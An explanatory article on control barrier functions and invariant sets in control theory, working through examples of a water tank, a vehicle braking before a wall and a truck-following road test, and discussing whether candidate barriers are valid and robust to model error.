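# Control barrier functions and invariant sets: keeping systems out of forbidden states

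## States, safe sets and barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function that engineers use to keep a controlled system out of states they have ruled out in advance. It assigns every state a number, which is negative if the state is forbidden and zero or more otherwise. If some available action can always stop that number from falling too fast, a controller that takes such actions will provably never bring the system into a forbidden state, however long it runs. The method comes from control theory, the study of how to steer things that change over time. Engineers have applied it to cars, drones, walking robots and robot arms, and researchers have since applied it or closely related methods to fisheries, epidemics and the output of language models.

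The proof is always about a model. It protects a real system only if the chosen state includes everything important, the rules by which that state changes are known well enough, the controller has enough power over it, and the forbidden region contains the harm that people want to avoid. All four conditions are easy to check for a water tank, so it is a good example for learning the mathematics.

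"Safety" here means only that bad things never happen. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this definition to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it for computer programs in 1977. It is distinct from liveness, which means that good things eventually happen. A system can therefore be safe without doing anything useful, like a tank that stays empty forever.

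### The tank and its state

Suppose a tank overflows when the water rises above 10 metres. The *state* is the water level x. In general the state is the list of quantities that, with future inputs, determines how a system evolves. The *input* u is what the controller can choose, here the net rate of filling in metres per hour, negative when the tank drains. The *dynamics* are the rule connecting the two:

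dx/dt = u

The *forbidden set* is every level above 10 metres, and the *safe set*, where the controller must keep the system, is every level up to 10. A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it stays in it for all later time. The safe set is not forward invariant under a constant inflow of 3 metres per hour. It is forward invariant under a float valve that sets the inflow to 0.5(10 − x), because the inflow falls to zero as the level x approaches 10 metres.

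If a tank's valve takes an hour to close, the level alone doesn't determine what happens next, because two tanks at 9 metres can have very different inflows. The state must then also include the current rate of inflow.

### Nagumo's condition

Checking forward invariance directly would mean following every possible trajectory forever. In 1942, the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found that it is enough to check that the motion does not point outward at any point on the set's boundary. He published in German, and no English version was easy to find until Menner and Lavretsky's *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024).

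The modern statement uses a *barrier function* h, a smooth function of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For a system dx/dt = f(x) with no input left to choose, the safe set is forward invariant if and only if

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0.

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, which points in the direction in which h rises fastest. For the tank, h = 10 − x is the distance left below the limit. It shrinks as fast as the water level rises, so the condition requires the net inflow to be zero or negative when the level is exactly 10 metres.

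The theorem also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, give the standard counterexample, h = x³ with dx/dt = −1. Because h is flat at x = 0, its time derivative, −3x², is zero there even though the state is moving. The condition therefore appears to hold, yet the state passes through zero into the forbidden region.

The dynamics must also fix a single future for each state. Suppose the water level in a tank follows dx/dt = 2√|x − 10|. At 10 metres the inflow is zero and the condition holds. A level that stays at 10 metres forever satisfies the equation, but so does one that rises as 10 + t². Nagumo named the two cases separately. In Menner and Lavretsky's translation, a set is "admissible" if at least one solution from each point stays in it for a while, and a "majorant" if every solution stays. Engineers usually want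 the second property, and they get it by assuming that f is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how sharply the rate of change can differ between neighbouring states.

Other mathematicians repeatedly rediscovered the result. Ames and colleagues mention Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis around 1970, and say that researchers working on barrier certificates appear to have rediscovered it again in the 2000s.

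### The viability kernel

Nagumo's theorem takes the motion as fixed. Once there is an input to choose, a more useful question is from which states *any* choice of inputs would keep the system within its constraints. The mathematicians who developed viability theory, which ecologists later took up for lakes and fish stocks, gave that set of states a name. The *viability kernel* of a set K is the largest part of K from which some choice of inputs keeps the system in K for ever. In the notation of Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, slightly simplified, it is

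Viab(K) = {x in K : there is an input u(·) such that x(t) stays in K for all t ≥ 0}.

If the tank's valve can shut at once, every level up to 10 metres is in the kernel. If instead the valve can reduce the inflow by at most 3 metres per hour in each hour, and there is no drain, a tank filling at 3 metres per hour takes an hour to stop and gains 1.5 metres in the meantime. Such a tank at 9 metres will overflow even if the valve starts closing immediately, so its state satisfies the constraint but lies outside the kernel. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, make the same point with a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

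The kernel can also be empty. If a storm adds 2 metres per hour and the pump removes at most 1, the tank overflows from every starting level, and even an empty tank lasts at most ten hours. *The method of characteristics revisited* gives the general result that when the kernel of a closed and bounded set is empty, there is a longest possible stay in the set, and some starting states achieve it.

The viability kernel determines what control can achieve, but *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) notes that it is not easy to compute in general. Most practical methods therefore use a smaller set that some controller can provably keep the system inside. This preserves the safety guarantee but reduces performance, because the controller also avoids states from which the system could have recovered.

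### Certificates for fixed systems

The term "barrier" entered this field from optimisation, where a barrier is a penalty that grows near the edge of the permitted region. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, wanted to verify hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches, as a heater under a thermostat does. Existing methods mostly computed the set of all states a system could reach, which is expensive. They proposed finding a single function B of the state with three properties:

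- B is positive everywhere in the unsafe set;
- B is zero or negative at every possible starting state;
- wherever B = 0, the dynamics do not increase B, whatever value an uncertain disturbance takes.

A trajectory starts where B is at or below zero and never reaches a state where B is positive. The signs are the reverse of those for h. For the float valve, B = x − 10 is a certificate because the inflow is zero when the water stands at 10 metres.

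The counterexample above also applies to the third property as printed. With dx/dt = −1 and B = −x³, a system that starts at x = 1 meets all three conditions but still reaches the unsafe state x = −1 two time units later. We can fix this by assuming a non-vanishing gradient, or by using the stricter version that Prajna and Jadbabaie also give, in which B must not increase anywhere. The functions that satisfy the stricter version also form a convex set, so when the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can search for one with standard convex optimisation.

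A barrier certificate checks a system that already has a controller, so it doesn't help in choosing the inflow. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer addressed that choice in 2007 with the first definition of a *control* barrier function. Ames and colleagues describe this condition as requiring that at each state, some input exists for which dh/dt ≥ 0.

This rule is too strict for the tank. With h = 10 − x, it forbids any inflow at any level, so a tank at 2 metres could never rise to 3. The rule makes the whole safe set forward invariant, but it also makes every smaller set {h ≥ c} inside it forward invariant, which safety does not require. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues add in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that the controller built on the 2007 definition could not take a desired input from a separate controller designed for performance, so it could not serve as a filter on one.

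### The control barrier function condition

Earlier conditions did not let h fall even when it was large. In 2014, Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada removed this restriction in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used a function that grows without bound at the boundary, such as B = 1/h, and required dB/dt ≤ γ/B for some positive constant γ. In terms of h, this condition is dh/dt ≥ −γh³, so h can fall quickly when it is large but hardly at all when it is close to zero.

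A function that is infinite at the boundary is awkward to compute with and has no meaning beyond it. The version now in general use comes from Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, which appeared in a journal in 2017, and it works with h itself. It applies to systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f is the drift, meaning what the system does when the input is zero, and g describes how the input acts. Many mechanical systems have this form. The function h is a *control barrier function*, or CBF, if at every relevant state some allowed input u satisfies

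dh/dt = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a *class-K function*, meaning that it is increasing and α(0) = 0. It sets how fast h may fall at each distance from the boundary. At the boundary, the right-hand side is zero, so the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition. Ames and colleagues point out that viability theory already contained the special case dh/dt ≥ −h.

The simplest choice is α(h) = ah with a positive constant a, and then the proof of invariance takes a few lines. Suppose the controller always picks an input that meets the condition, so that dh/dt + ah ≥ 0. Multiply by exp(at), which is positive. The left-hand side becomes the derivative of exp(at)·h, so that product never decreases, and therefore

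h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−at).

The margin h stays above a decaying exponential. An exponential that starts positive approaches zero but never reaches it, so h never becomes negative. For any other α, we compare h with the solution of dy/dt = −α(y) that starts from the same value. If α is not too steep at zero, that solution cannot cross zero either, because zero is an equilibrium.

Ames and colleagues state the general theorem for any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the condition, again provided that the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary. Konda and colleagues later showed that this gradient requirement is unnecessary if the inequality holds on both sides of the boundary and solutions of the comparison equation that start at zero cannot become negative.

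If the condition also holds outside the safe set, it moves the system back toward the set after a disturbance. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the controller has to make h rise. For example, if a gust or a bad sensor reading leaves the water at 10.2 metres, then with a = 0.5 the water must drain at 0.1 metres per hour or faster, which is possible only if the tank has a drain.

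Conversely, if a safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, and some controller can keep the system inside, then h meets the CBF condition on that set for a suitable α. Under these conditions, requiring an inequality over the whole set is in principle no more restrictive than Nagumo's boundary condition. Neither direction of the theorem provides the function h. Someone has to propose a *candidate barrier* and prove that an allowed input always exists, which becomes difficult once the inputs have limits.

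### The safety filter

A CBF does not run the tank. Some other controller, the *nominal controller*, pursues the task and asks for an input k(x). A *safety filter* sits between that controller and the valve and changes the request only when it has to. For a system of the form above, the CBF condition is linear in u, so the filter can find the safe input closest to the request by solving a small optimisation problem at each moment:

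minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² over the allowed inputs u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a *quadratic program*, which minimizes a quadratic function subject to linear constraints (limits on the input are usually linear too). Computers can solve such problems many times a second. With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has an explicit formula. The filter leaves the request unchanged if it satisfies the constraint and otherwise moves it the shortest distance to the edge of the permitted region.

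For the tank, take α(h) = 0.5h. Since dh/dt = −u, the constraint is

u ≤ 0.5(10 − x).

At 8 metres the permitted inflow is at most 1 metre per hour. If the nominal controller asks for 3, the filter cuts it to 1. If it asks for 0.7, nothing changes. Suppose the controller keeps asking for 3, so that the filter stays active. The level then obeys dx/dt = 0.5(10 − x), and from 8 metres it follows

x(t) = 10 − 2exp(−0.5t).

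The water reaches about 9.26 metres after two hours and about 9.99 metres after ten. Without the filter, the tank would have overflowed after forty minutes.

The constant 0.5 is a design choice. With that value, the filter starts to reduce a request for 3 metres per hour at a level of 4 metres. With a constant of 5, it would start at 9.4 metres. The theorem holds for both values, but the larger one makes the filter interfere less and leaves less margin for a slow valve or a wrong reading.

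A filter built on Nagumo's condition alone would let every command through until the water reached 10 metres, then shut the valve. This works in exact arithmetic, but if a real tank's controller reads the level once a minute, an inflow that raises the water 3 metres per hour can overshoot the limit by 5 centimetres before the next reading. The condition applies only on the boundary, and *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives this limitation as the motive for developing CBFs.

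A CBF filter can have this problem too, because the proof assumes that the input adjusts continuously. If the tank's controller updates only every three hours, it will set the inflow to 1 metre per hour when the water is at 8 metres, and the water will be at 11 metres by the next update. This tank stays safe if the controller updates at least every two hours. Wabersich and colleagues note that Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart for systems that move in discrete steps, since a step can jump over the boundary, and that such systems need their own conditions.

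When the task and the constraint conflict, the controller satisfies the constraint. Ames and colleagues put both in the same quadratic program, with the CBF condition as a hard requirement and the task as a soft one that the program may violate for a penalty. This method has since become routine in engineering. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions* documents it as a feature of the Simulink design software, and *Control of Flight* (2026) lists Nagumo's theorem and the quadratic program as the theoretical basis for flight controllers that stay within operating limits.

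### Other routes to a safe set

Engineers have two main alternatives to writing down a CBF by hand. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* solves a partial differential equation to compute, for every state, the smallest margin to the forbidden set that the system would ever have under the best possible control. The states where that margin is not negative make up the viability kernel. A *predictive safety filter* checks each requested input by searching for a short backup plan that begins with that input and ends in a small set already known to be safe. If it finds none, it substitutes the nearest input that has such a plan.

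Wabersich and colleagues compared the approaches on an upright pendulum with a weak motor. For six seconds, the nominal controller requested inputs that would push the pendulum past its limits on angle and speed. A filter that switches only at the boundary kept the pendulum safe, but the motor input chattered and the safe set was small. Reachability gave a much larger safe set after about a minute of computing on a grid of 101 by 201 points. The computation grows steeply with each added state variable, so the method is hard to use on large systems. The CBF filter removed the chatter and took little computation to run, but its safe set was smaller than the one found by reachability. A predictive filter that predicted twenty steps ahead was both smooth and permissive, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation while the system ran. With only two steps of prediction, it changed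 the requested inputs more than any CBF or reachability filter did.

An ideal filter, computed with knowledge of all future requests, overrode the controller for about the first two seconds and did not intervene again during the run. No practical filter in the comparison behaved like this. The quadratic program finds the smallest correction at each instant, but many such corrections can add up to more interference than a single larger one made early.

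Choosing between these methods is mostly a matter of deciding when to do the computation. A CBF needs the least computation while the system runs because the designer has already done the hard part, finding h. There is still no general method for finding it. *Designing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls the systematic design of CBFs an open problem and lists attempts that use machine learning, polynomial optimisation, expert demonstrations and searches for counterexamples.

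## A vehicle braking before an obstacle: when a barrier function is valid

A vehicle approaching an obstacle is like the tank with a slow valve, because it keeps moving after the brakes engage. A barrier function based on distance alone can therefore fail.

### The stopping distance

Suppose a vehicle drives straight toward a wall. Let p be its distance from the wall in metres and v the rate at which p changes, so that v is negative when the vehicle approaches. The controller chooses the acceleration u, up to a limit u_max in either direction. The state is the pair (p, v), and the dynamics are

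dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, |u| ≤ u_max.

Control engineers call this system a *double integrator*, because integrating the input twice gives the position. The forbidden set is p < 0, where the vehicle has gone through the wall.

No controller can make the set p ≥ 0 forward invariant. If the vehicle is at p = 0 with negative v and u is constant, its distance after t seconds is vt + ut²/2. For small enough t, the first term outweighs the second however strong the brakes are, so p immediately becomes negative.

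To find the states from which the vehicle can stop, assume full braking. The velocity is then v + u_max·t, which reaches zero after |v|/u_max seconds, and in that time the vehicle covers v²/(2u_max). It can avoid the wall only if

p ≥ v²/(2u_max) when v < 0.

Under full braking at u_max = 5 m/s², a vehicle closing at 4 m/s stops in 0.8 seconds and 1.6 metres. At 8 m/s it needs 6.4 metres. No other input stops it in a shorter distance, because full braking gives the largest p at every later moment until the vehicle stops. The viability kernel consists of the approaching states where p is at least the stopping distance, and the states where p ≥ 0 and the vehicle is not approaching.

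This calculation also gives a working control barrier function. Take h = p − v²/(2u_max) while the vehicle approaches and h = p otherwise. During the approach,

dh/dt = v(1 − u/u_max),

which is zero under full braking. An allowed input therefore always satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h), whatever class-K function α the designer picks. On the boundary of the set, full braking is the only input that does.

### Barriers in which the input does not appear

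Few systems have a kernel that can be written in one line, so designers usually start from geometry, which here means h = p. The time derivative of h is v, which does not contain u, so the CBF condition becomes v ≥ −α(p). Whether this holds depends only on the current state, so a filter cannot enforce it by choosing u. The acceleration first appears in the second derivative of p, so engineers say that p has *relative degree two*.

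Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, met the same problem with a car that must stay a fixed distance behind another. Their solution is to apply the barrier condition repeatedly until the input appears. For the wall, this means defining

ψ₀ = p
ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀)
ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁)

and choosing u so that ψ₂ ≥ 0. By the argument for an ordinary CBF, ψ₁ then never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above, and the same follows for ψ₀. If an allowed input can always keep ψ₂ ≥ 0, then p is a *high-order control barrier function*. The safe set is the set of states where ψ₀ and ψ₁ are both zero or positive. The vehicle has to start there, and Xiao and Belta point out that no choice of α₁ helps one that starts at the boundary and is already moving outward.

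With α₁ and α₂ both equal to multiplication by a constant gain a, ψ₁ = v + ap. The safe set then limits the closing speed to a times the distance, and the condition ψ₂ ≥ 0 becomes

u ≥ −2av − a²p.

A filter can enforce this if the brakes are strong enough. For a given closing speed |v|, the condition is hardest to meet at the edge of the safe set, where |v| = ap and the required braking is a|v|. An allowed input therefore exists everywhere only if a times the top speed is at most u_max. The numbers below are for a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² and never exceeds 4 m/s.

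| Gain a | Closest permitted distance at 4 m/s | Braking required there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 m | 4 m/s² |
| 1.25 | 3.2 m | 5 m/s² |
| 2 | 2.0 m | 8 m/s² |
| 3 | 1.33 m | 12 m/s² |

A small gain makes the vehicle slow down far from the wall, so it never needs to brake hard. A large gain lets it approach so fast that it would need to brake harder than it can. The largest gain that works, 1.25, keeps the vehicle twice as far from the wall as the 1.6 metres it needs to stop. With a gain of 2, the vehicle could still stop from every state in the set, but in some of those states no allowed input satisfies the filter's condition. With a gain of 3, the supposedly safe set includes states from which a crash is unavoidable.

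Choosing α₁(p) = √(2u_max·p) removes the extra caution, because the condition ψ₁ ≥ 0 then becomes v ≥ −√(2u_max·p), which is the exact kernel. However, the square root is infinitely steep at p = 0, where the vehicle touches the wall, so at that point α₁ lacks the smoothness that the high-order theorem requires.

### Adaptive cruise control and infeasible filters

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down behind other cars, was an early application of CBFs. In the first version, the car in front drove at constant speed. Ames and colleagues then extended the method to a lead car whose speed varies and a following car with limited braking force.

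In the 2014 version of the problem, the distance d to the car in front must be at least 1.8 times the follower's speed v (taken as positive), a gap of 1.8 seconds. The barrier h = d − 1.8v already includes the speed, so the acceleration appears in dh/dt and the first-order condition is enough, but the brakes may still be too weak. In *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2021) limited the car to a quarter of gravitational acceleration, about 2.5 m/s². If air and rolling resistance are ignored, braking that hard can keep h from falling only when the closing speed is at most about 4.4 m/s. A car that reaches the boundary of the set while closing faster than that will break the rule whatever its controller does.

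They then simulated the 2014 controller and capped its commands at what the brakes could deliver. It began braking at 5.0 seconds, reached the braking limit at 5.9 seconds and left the safe set. Their own controller, whose barrier took the limit into account, began braking at 2.9 seconds and stayed inside the set.

When no allowed input meets the CBF condition, the quadratic program has no solution. The software still has to send the brakes a command, perhaps a clipped one or the previous one. The vehicle may still stop in time, but from then on the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee it.

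### Candidate and valid barriers

*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) argues that work on robot safety often leaves out the check that an allowed input exists. It separates *candidate* barriers from *valid* ones. A candidate is any smooth function that is negative in every forbidden state. It becomes valid once someone has shown that, at every state in the claimed safe set, an input within the true limits satisfies the CBF condition. The distance to the wall and the 1.8-second rule with weak brakes are only candidates.

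Other papers make a similar distinction. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) also makes feasibility part of the definition of a valid CBF. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) reserves the name "constraint set" for the region the user specifies, because limited inputs may make it impossible to keep the system there.

To show what goes wrong without the check, Kim states a deliberately empty theorem: if some controller keeps the system in a set forever, then the set is forward invariant under that controller. By this reasoning, a vehicle that is touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light is safe, since a safe controller is assumed to exist. The standard CBF theorem has content because its premise is an inequality that can be checked at each state, but an author who assumes the inequality without checking it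 has proved no more than the empty theorem does.

Kim also criticizes the systems that researchers choose for their demonstrations. A system is *passively safe* with respect to a set if it stays in the set when the input is zero. The simplest example is a *single integrator*, dx/dt = u, in which the controller sets the velocity directly. A robot with these dynamics can stop instantly, so it can avoid any fixed obstacle by standing still. The water tank with an instant valve is also a single integrator, as is a robot arm in the common simplified model that assumes a fast inner controller can deliver any joint velocity on command.

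Kim describes a flawed argument in which an author states the theorem for general systems, proposes a barrier based on the distance to an obstacle, builds a quadratic program and then tests it on a single integrator. The robot avoids every obstacle, but a much cruder method would also have worked, and the test provides no evidence about robots with inertia. Kim presents this as a pattern but doesn't count the papers that follow it, so it is hard to say how common the error is. Single integrators are not always trivial, however. If the obstacles move, standing still may not be safe, and the designer needs a bound on how fast the obstacles can approach.

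Putting the barrier condition into a cost function does not solve the problem either. A learning system that is penalized for violating the condition can still violate it when the gain from faster progress outweighs the penalty. Kim calls such systems "safety-informed" rather than safe.

### Kim's simulations

Kim tested these claims in a simulated room 10 metres square, with ten randomly placed round obstacles of radius 0.4 metres. Kim ran 100 trials per setting, with different starting points and goals. The trials compared a CBF filter, in its high-order form where the system needed it, with a controller that used a naive constraint. The naive constraint only required the robot's predicted position one or two time steps of 0.01 seconds ahead to be clear of obstacles.

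The single integrator had no collisions under either controller, at any of the five gains tested for the CBF filter. A simulated three-joint arm controlled by joint velocity gave the same result.

By contrast, the double integrator, with acceleration limited to 5 m/s², collided in 87 to 93% of trials under the naive constraint, depending on its top speed. At 1 m/s the robot needs 10 centimetres to stop but travels only 2 centimetres in two time steps, so the constraint has no effect until it is too late to brake.

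The high-order CBF used the same gain at both levels, and its results depended mainly on that gain. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision.

| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

The collision rate therefore ranged from 0 to 82% with the same theorem and barrier. The quadratic program was infeasible in at most 8% of trials in any setting, so most collisions occurred without that warning.

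The wall calculation does not predict all of these figures. For a single wall, a gain of 5 at 1 m/s requires exactly the 5 m/s² that is available, yet half of those trials ended in a collision. A likely reason is that the room has ten obstacles, and braking or steering to avoid one can conflict with avoiding another, so a barrier that is valid for each obstacle separately may not be valid for all of them together.

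The zeros in the table do not prove that gains of 1 and 2 are valid, and Kim does not claim that they do. If the true collision rate were 3%, 100 trials would still produce no collisions about one time in twenty. More trials would lower that chance, but they would still cover only the states they happen to visit.

Repeated successful tests can fail to reveal that a barrier function is invalid. Suppose the gain is 3 and the vehicle approaches the obstacle from far away at 4 m/s. The filter starts to brake at about 2.7 metres and never needs more than 4.4 m/s², so the vehicle stops safely every time. Now suppose the obstacle first comes into view at 1.4 metres. This state is in the claimed safe set, because 3 times 1.4 is more than 4, but the vehicle needs 1.6 metres to stop, so it crashes. That one crash is enough to refute the claim that the set is safe, and no number of tests from far away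 would have revealed the problem.

A separate benchmark shows the same weakness in a more realistic vehicle. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) modelled a car on a race track with five state variables, namely two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. They built a high-order CBF from the distance to the edge of the track and compared its safe set with a numerically computed viability kernel. The high-order CBF had a false-safe rate of 26%, meaning that it often classed unsafe states as safe, and only 68 of 100 runs were free of collisions. A filter based on the computed kernel had no collisions. It was also less restrictive in practice, letting the car drive faster and pass about 80 checkpoints per run, compared with 39 in the collision-free runs of the high-order filter.

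### Computing a valid set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives the most complete answer by computing the best achievable margin for every state. For the wall, it gives the safe set p ≥ v²/(2u_max). Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid. Wang and colleagues used about 159 million grid points for their five-variable car. Each further variable multiplies the number of points, and a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six state variables on standard hardware, unless the system splits into smaller independent parts. A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen, a position and a velocity for each joint.

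*Sum-of-squares programming* avoids the grid by working with polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, can never be negative. If the dynamics and the barrier are polynomials, the designer can write the barrier condition as a requirement that certain polynomials be sums of squares, and a convex optimiser can search for suitable coefficients. A solution covers every state in a region, including those between grid points. However, the problem grows quickly with the number of state variables. For polynomials of degree eight, the optimiser works with a matrix of 15 rows when there are two state variables and 1,001 rows when there are ten. Searching for the barrier and the controller together also makes the problem non-convex, so in practice engineers fix one while they improve the other, which need not find the best pair.

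Agrawal and Panagou take a different approach with their *input-constrained CBFs*. They start from a candidate h and remove the states where the limited input is too weak. The first step is to define

b₁(x) = the minimum, over all allowed inputs u, of dh/dt + α₀(h),

and keep only the states where h and b₁ are both zero or positive. At any remaining state where h = 0, even the worst allowed input cannot make h fall. The problem is now to keep b₁ from becoming negative. If no allowed input can do that everywhere in the remaining set, the designer repeats the step with b₁ in place of h, or tries a different α₀.

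One of their examples is the system dx/dt = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, where x must stay at or below 2. At x = 2, even the strongest input, u = −1, leaves x rising. The input can stop x from rising only when x ≤ 1. With h = 2 − x and α₀(h) = 2h, the formula gives b₁ = 3 − 3x, so the remaining set is x ≤ 1, which is exactly the viability kernel. With α₀(h) = 5h, b₁ is 9 − 6x and the remaining set extends to x = 1.5. There, u = −1 still leaves x rising at 0.5 per second, so the barrier fails the final check.

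For the vehicle and the wall, one such step produces the same function ψ₁ as the high-order method, because the input does not appear in dh/dt. The input-constrained method adds the final check that the brakes are strong enough.

In the cruise-control problem, Agrawal and Panagou made this check by searching the remaining set for the state where the condition was hardest to satisfy. The margin at the worst state they found was 2.33, and any value of zero or more passes. The search is a non-convex optimisation, so a standard solver can return a state that is only locally the worst. The result is good evidence of validity, but it is a proof only if the solver found the true minimum. The method needs no grid to construct the barrier, and they also applied it to a simulated spacecraft docking with five state variables. However, the designer has to choose the α functions by hand, and the derivatives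 become long expressions. Agrawal and Panagou left the comparison with reachability on larger systems to later work.

A designer who already knows a safe emergency manoeuvre can instead use the *backup* method, which is meant for systems where tight input limits make a barrier hard to verify. The controller simulates the same manoeuvre from each new state and checks that it ends safely, whereas the predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends this method. With full braking as the manoeuvre, the method recovers the exact kernel for the wall. A poor manoeuvre gives a small safe set, and the simulations take time while the system runs. In the race-track benchmark, Wang and colleagues tried to save computation by merging the method's many constraints into one smooth function. The safe set was fairly accurate, but only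 73 of 100 runs were free of collisions. They suspect that the smoothing caused the failures.

For larger machines, engineers often compute the barrier for a simplified model and have a second controller make the real machine follow it. They have controlled drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots this way. The safety guarantee also holds for the real machine if it corrects its tracking errors at least as fast as the simplified model is allowed to approach the boundary. Wang and colleagues used this approach on a racing car with seven state variables, computing the barrier for a model with four. Because they could not easily measure how fast their tracking controller corrected errors, they tuned the filter by experiment. Their usual gain of 2 gave a collision-free rate of 98%, and either a lower gain or a small extra safety margin raised it to 100%.

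## An automated truck with an inaccurate model

A barrier function that keeps a vehicle safe in a model can fail on the real vehicle, because the real vehicle does not behave exactly as the model predicts. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022), Alan, Taylor and colleagues saw this happen on a full-size truck, measured the mismatch, and redesigned the safety filter to allow for it.

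### The first road test

The vehicle was the tractor unit of a heavy lorry, without a trailer. A computer controlled its engine and brakes while a human driver steered. Its task was to follow another vehicle, using that vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, which it received by radio. Let D be the gap, v the truck's speed, and v_L and a_L the speed and acceleration of the vehicle in front. The model is

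dD/dt = v_L − v, dv/dt = u, dv_L/dt = a_L.

The input u is the acceleration that the controller commands, and the model assumes that the truck achieves it at once.

The barrier function is h = D − ρ, where ρ is the required gap, which depends on both vehicles' speeds. The required gap is 2 metres when both vehicles stand still and about 21.5 metres when both travel at 16 m/s. In simulation, the filter kept h nonnegative when the vehicle in front braked hard from 16 m/s.

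On the road, the truck consistently came closer than the required gap, with or without the filter. To make the runs comparable, Alan and colleagues recorded one hard-braking manoeuvre, sent the recording to the truck in every run as if it came from the vehicle ahead, and used it to compute h. The truck's engine and brakes responded late, and at worst the actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by about 4 m/s², close to the maximum braking of 5 m/s² in the wall example.

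They treated the difference as a disturbance d, so that dv/dt = u + d, instead of modelling the engine and brakes in detail. They assumed that the size of d never exceeds δ = 4.5 m/s², slightly more than the largest value they had measured.

### Input-to-state safety

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, proposed a weaker guarantee for such cases. A disturbance may push the system out of the safe set, but only by a limited amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. A system is *input-to-state safe* if, for every bound δ on the disturbance, some enlarged safe set is forward invariant, and the enlargement shrinks to zero as δ does.

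Suppose the disturbance enters together with the input:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(u + d), ‖d‖ ≤ δ.

The disturbance's effect on h depends on L_g h = ∇h·g, the change in dh/dt per unit of input. When the truck and the vehicle ahead both travel at 16 m/s, L_g h is about −1.58, so each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration makes h fall 1.58 m/s faster. A disturbance of 4.5 m/s² can therefore make h fall about 7 m/s faster than the original filter allows for.

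The robust filter adds a term to the required rate. With α(h) = γh and a positive constant ε that the designer chooses, it requires

∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −γh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε.

The disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most ‖L_g h‖δ, so

dh/dt ≥ −γh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε − ‖L_g h‖δ.

The last two terms equal (‖L_g h‖/√ε − δ√ε/2)² − εδ²/4. A square is never negative, which leaves

dh/dt ≥ −γh − εδ²/4.

If we define k = h + εδ²/(4γ), the inequality becomes dk/dt ≥ −γk, the ordinary barrier condition for k. The larger set h ≥ −εδ²/(4γ) is therefore forward invariant, provided the filter can meet its requirement everywhere in that set. The theorem assumes unlimited inputs, so the designer of a truck with weak brakes has to check this separately.

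For the truck, γ is 0.1 per second. With ε = 0.8 the formula gives h ≥ −2δ², so h can fall to 2 metres below zero if the disturbance is at most 1 m/s², 40.5 metres below if it is at most 4.5 m/s², and 162 metres below if it is at most 9 m/s². Because this limit grows in proportion to δ², the designer must make ε four times smaller to keep the same guarantee when δ doubles, which makes the added term four times larger.

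The filter's formula contains ε but not δ, so the controller works the same way whether or not anyone knows how large the disturbance is. Without a known bound on δ, however, there is no guaranteed limit on how far h can fall. The figure of 4.5 m/s² comes from test runs with one truck, and a slippery road or a loaded trailer might produce a larger error. A bound is even harder to justify for people who change their behaviour in response to a policy, or for software exposed to influences its designers did not model.

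### What the robust term costs

A guarantee of h ≥ −40.5 metres is useless in traffic because the required gap at 16 m/s is only 21.5 metres, so the guaranteed set includes states in which the truck has already hit the vehicle ahead. Yet in the road tests with ε = 0.8, h never fell below 22 metres. The truck followed at about 50 metres, although the cruise controller aimed for 25, and this made braking easy. It stayed that far back because the robust condition requires γh to be at least ‖L_g h‖²/ε at a steady speed, when h is constant. This gives h ≥ 31 metres and a gap of about 53 metres, close to the gap in the tests.

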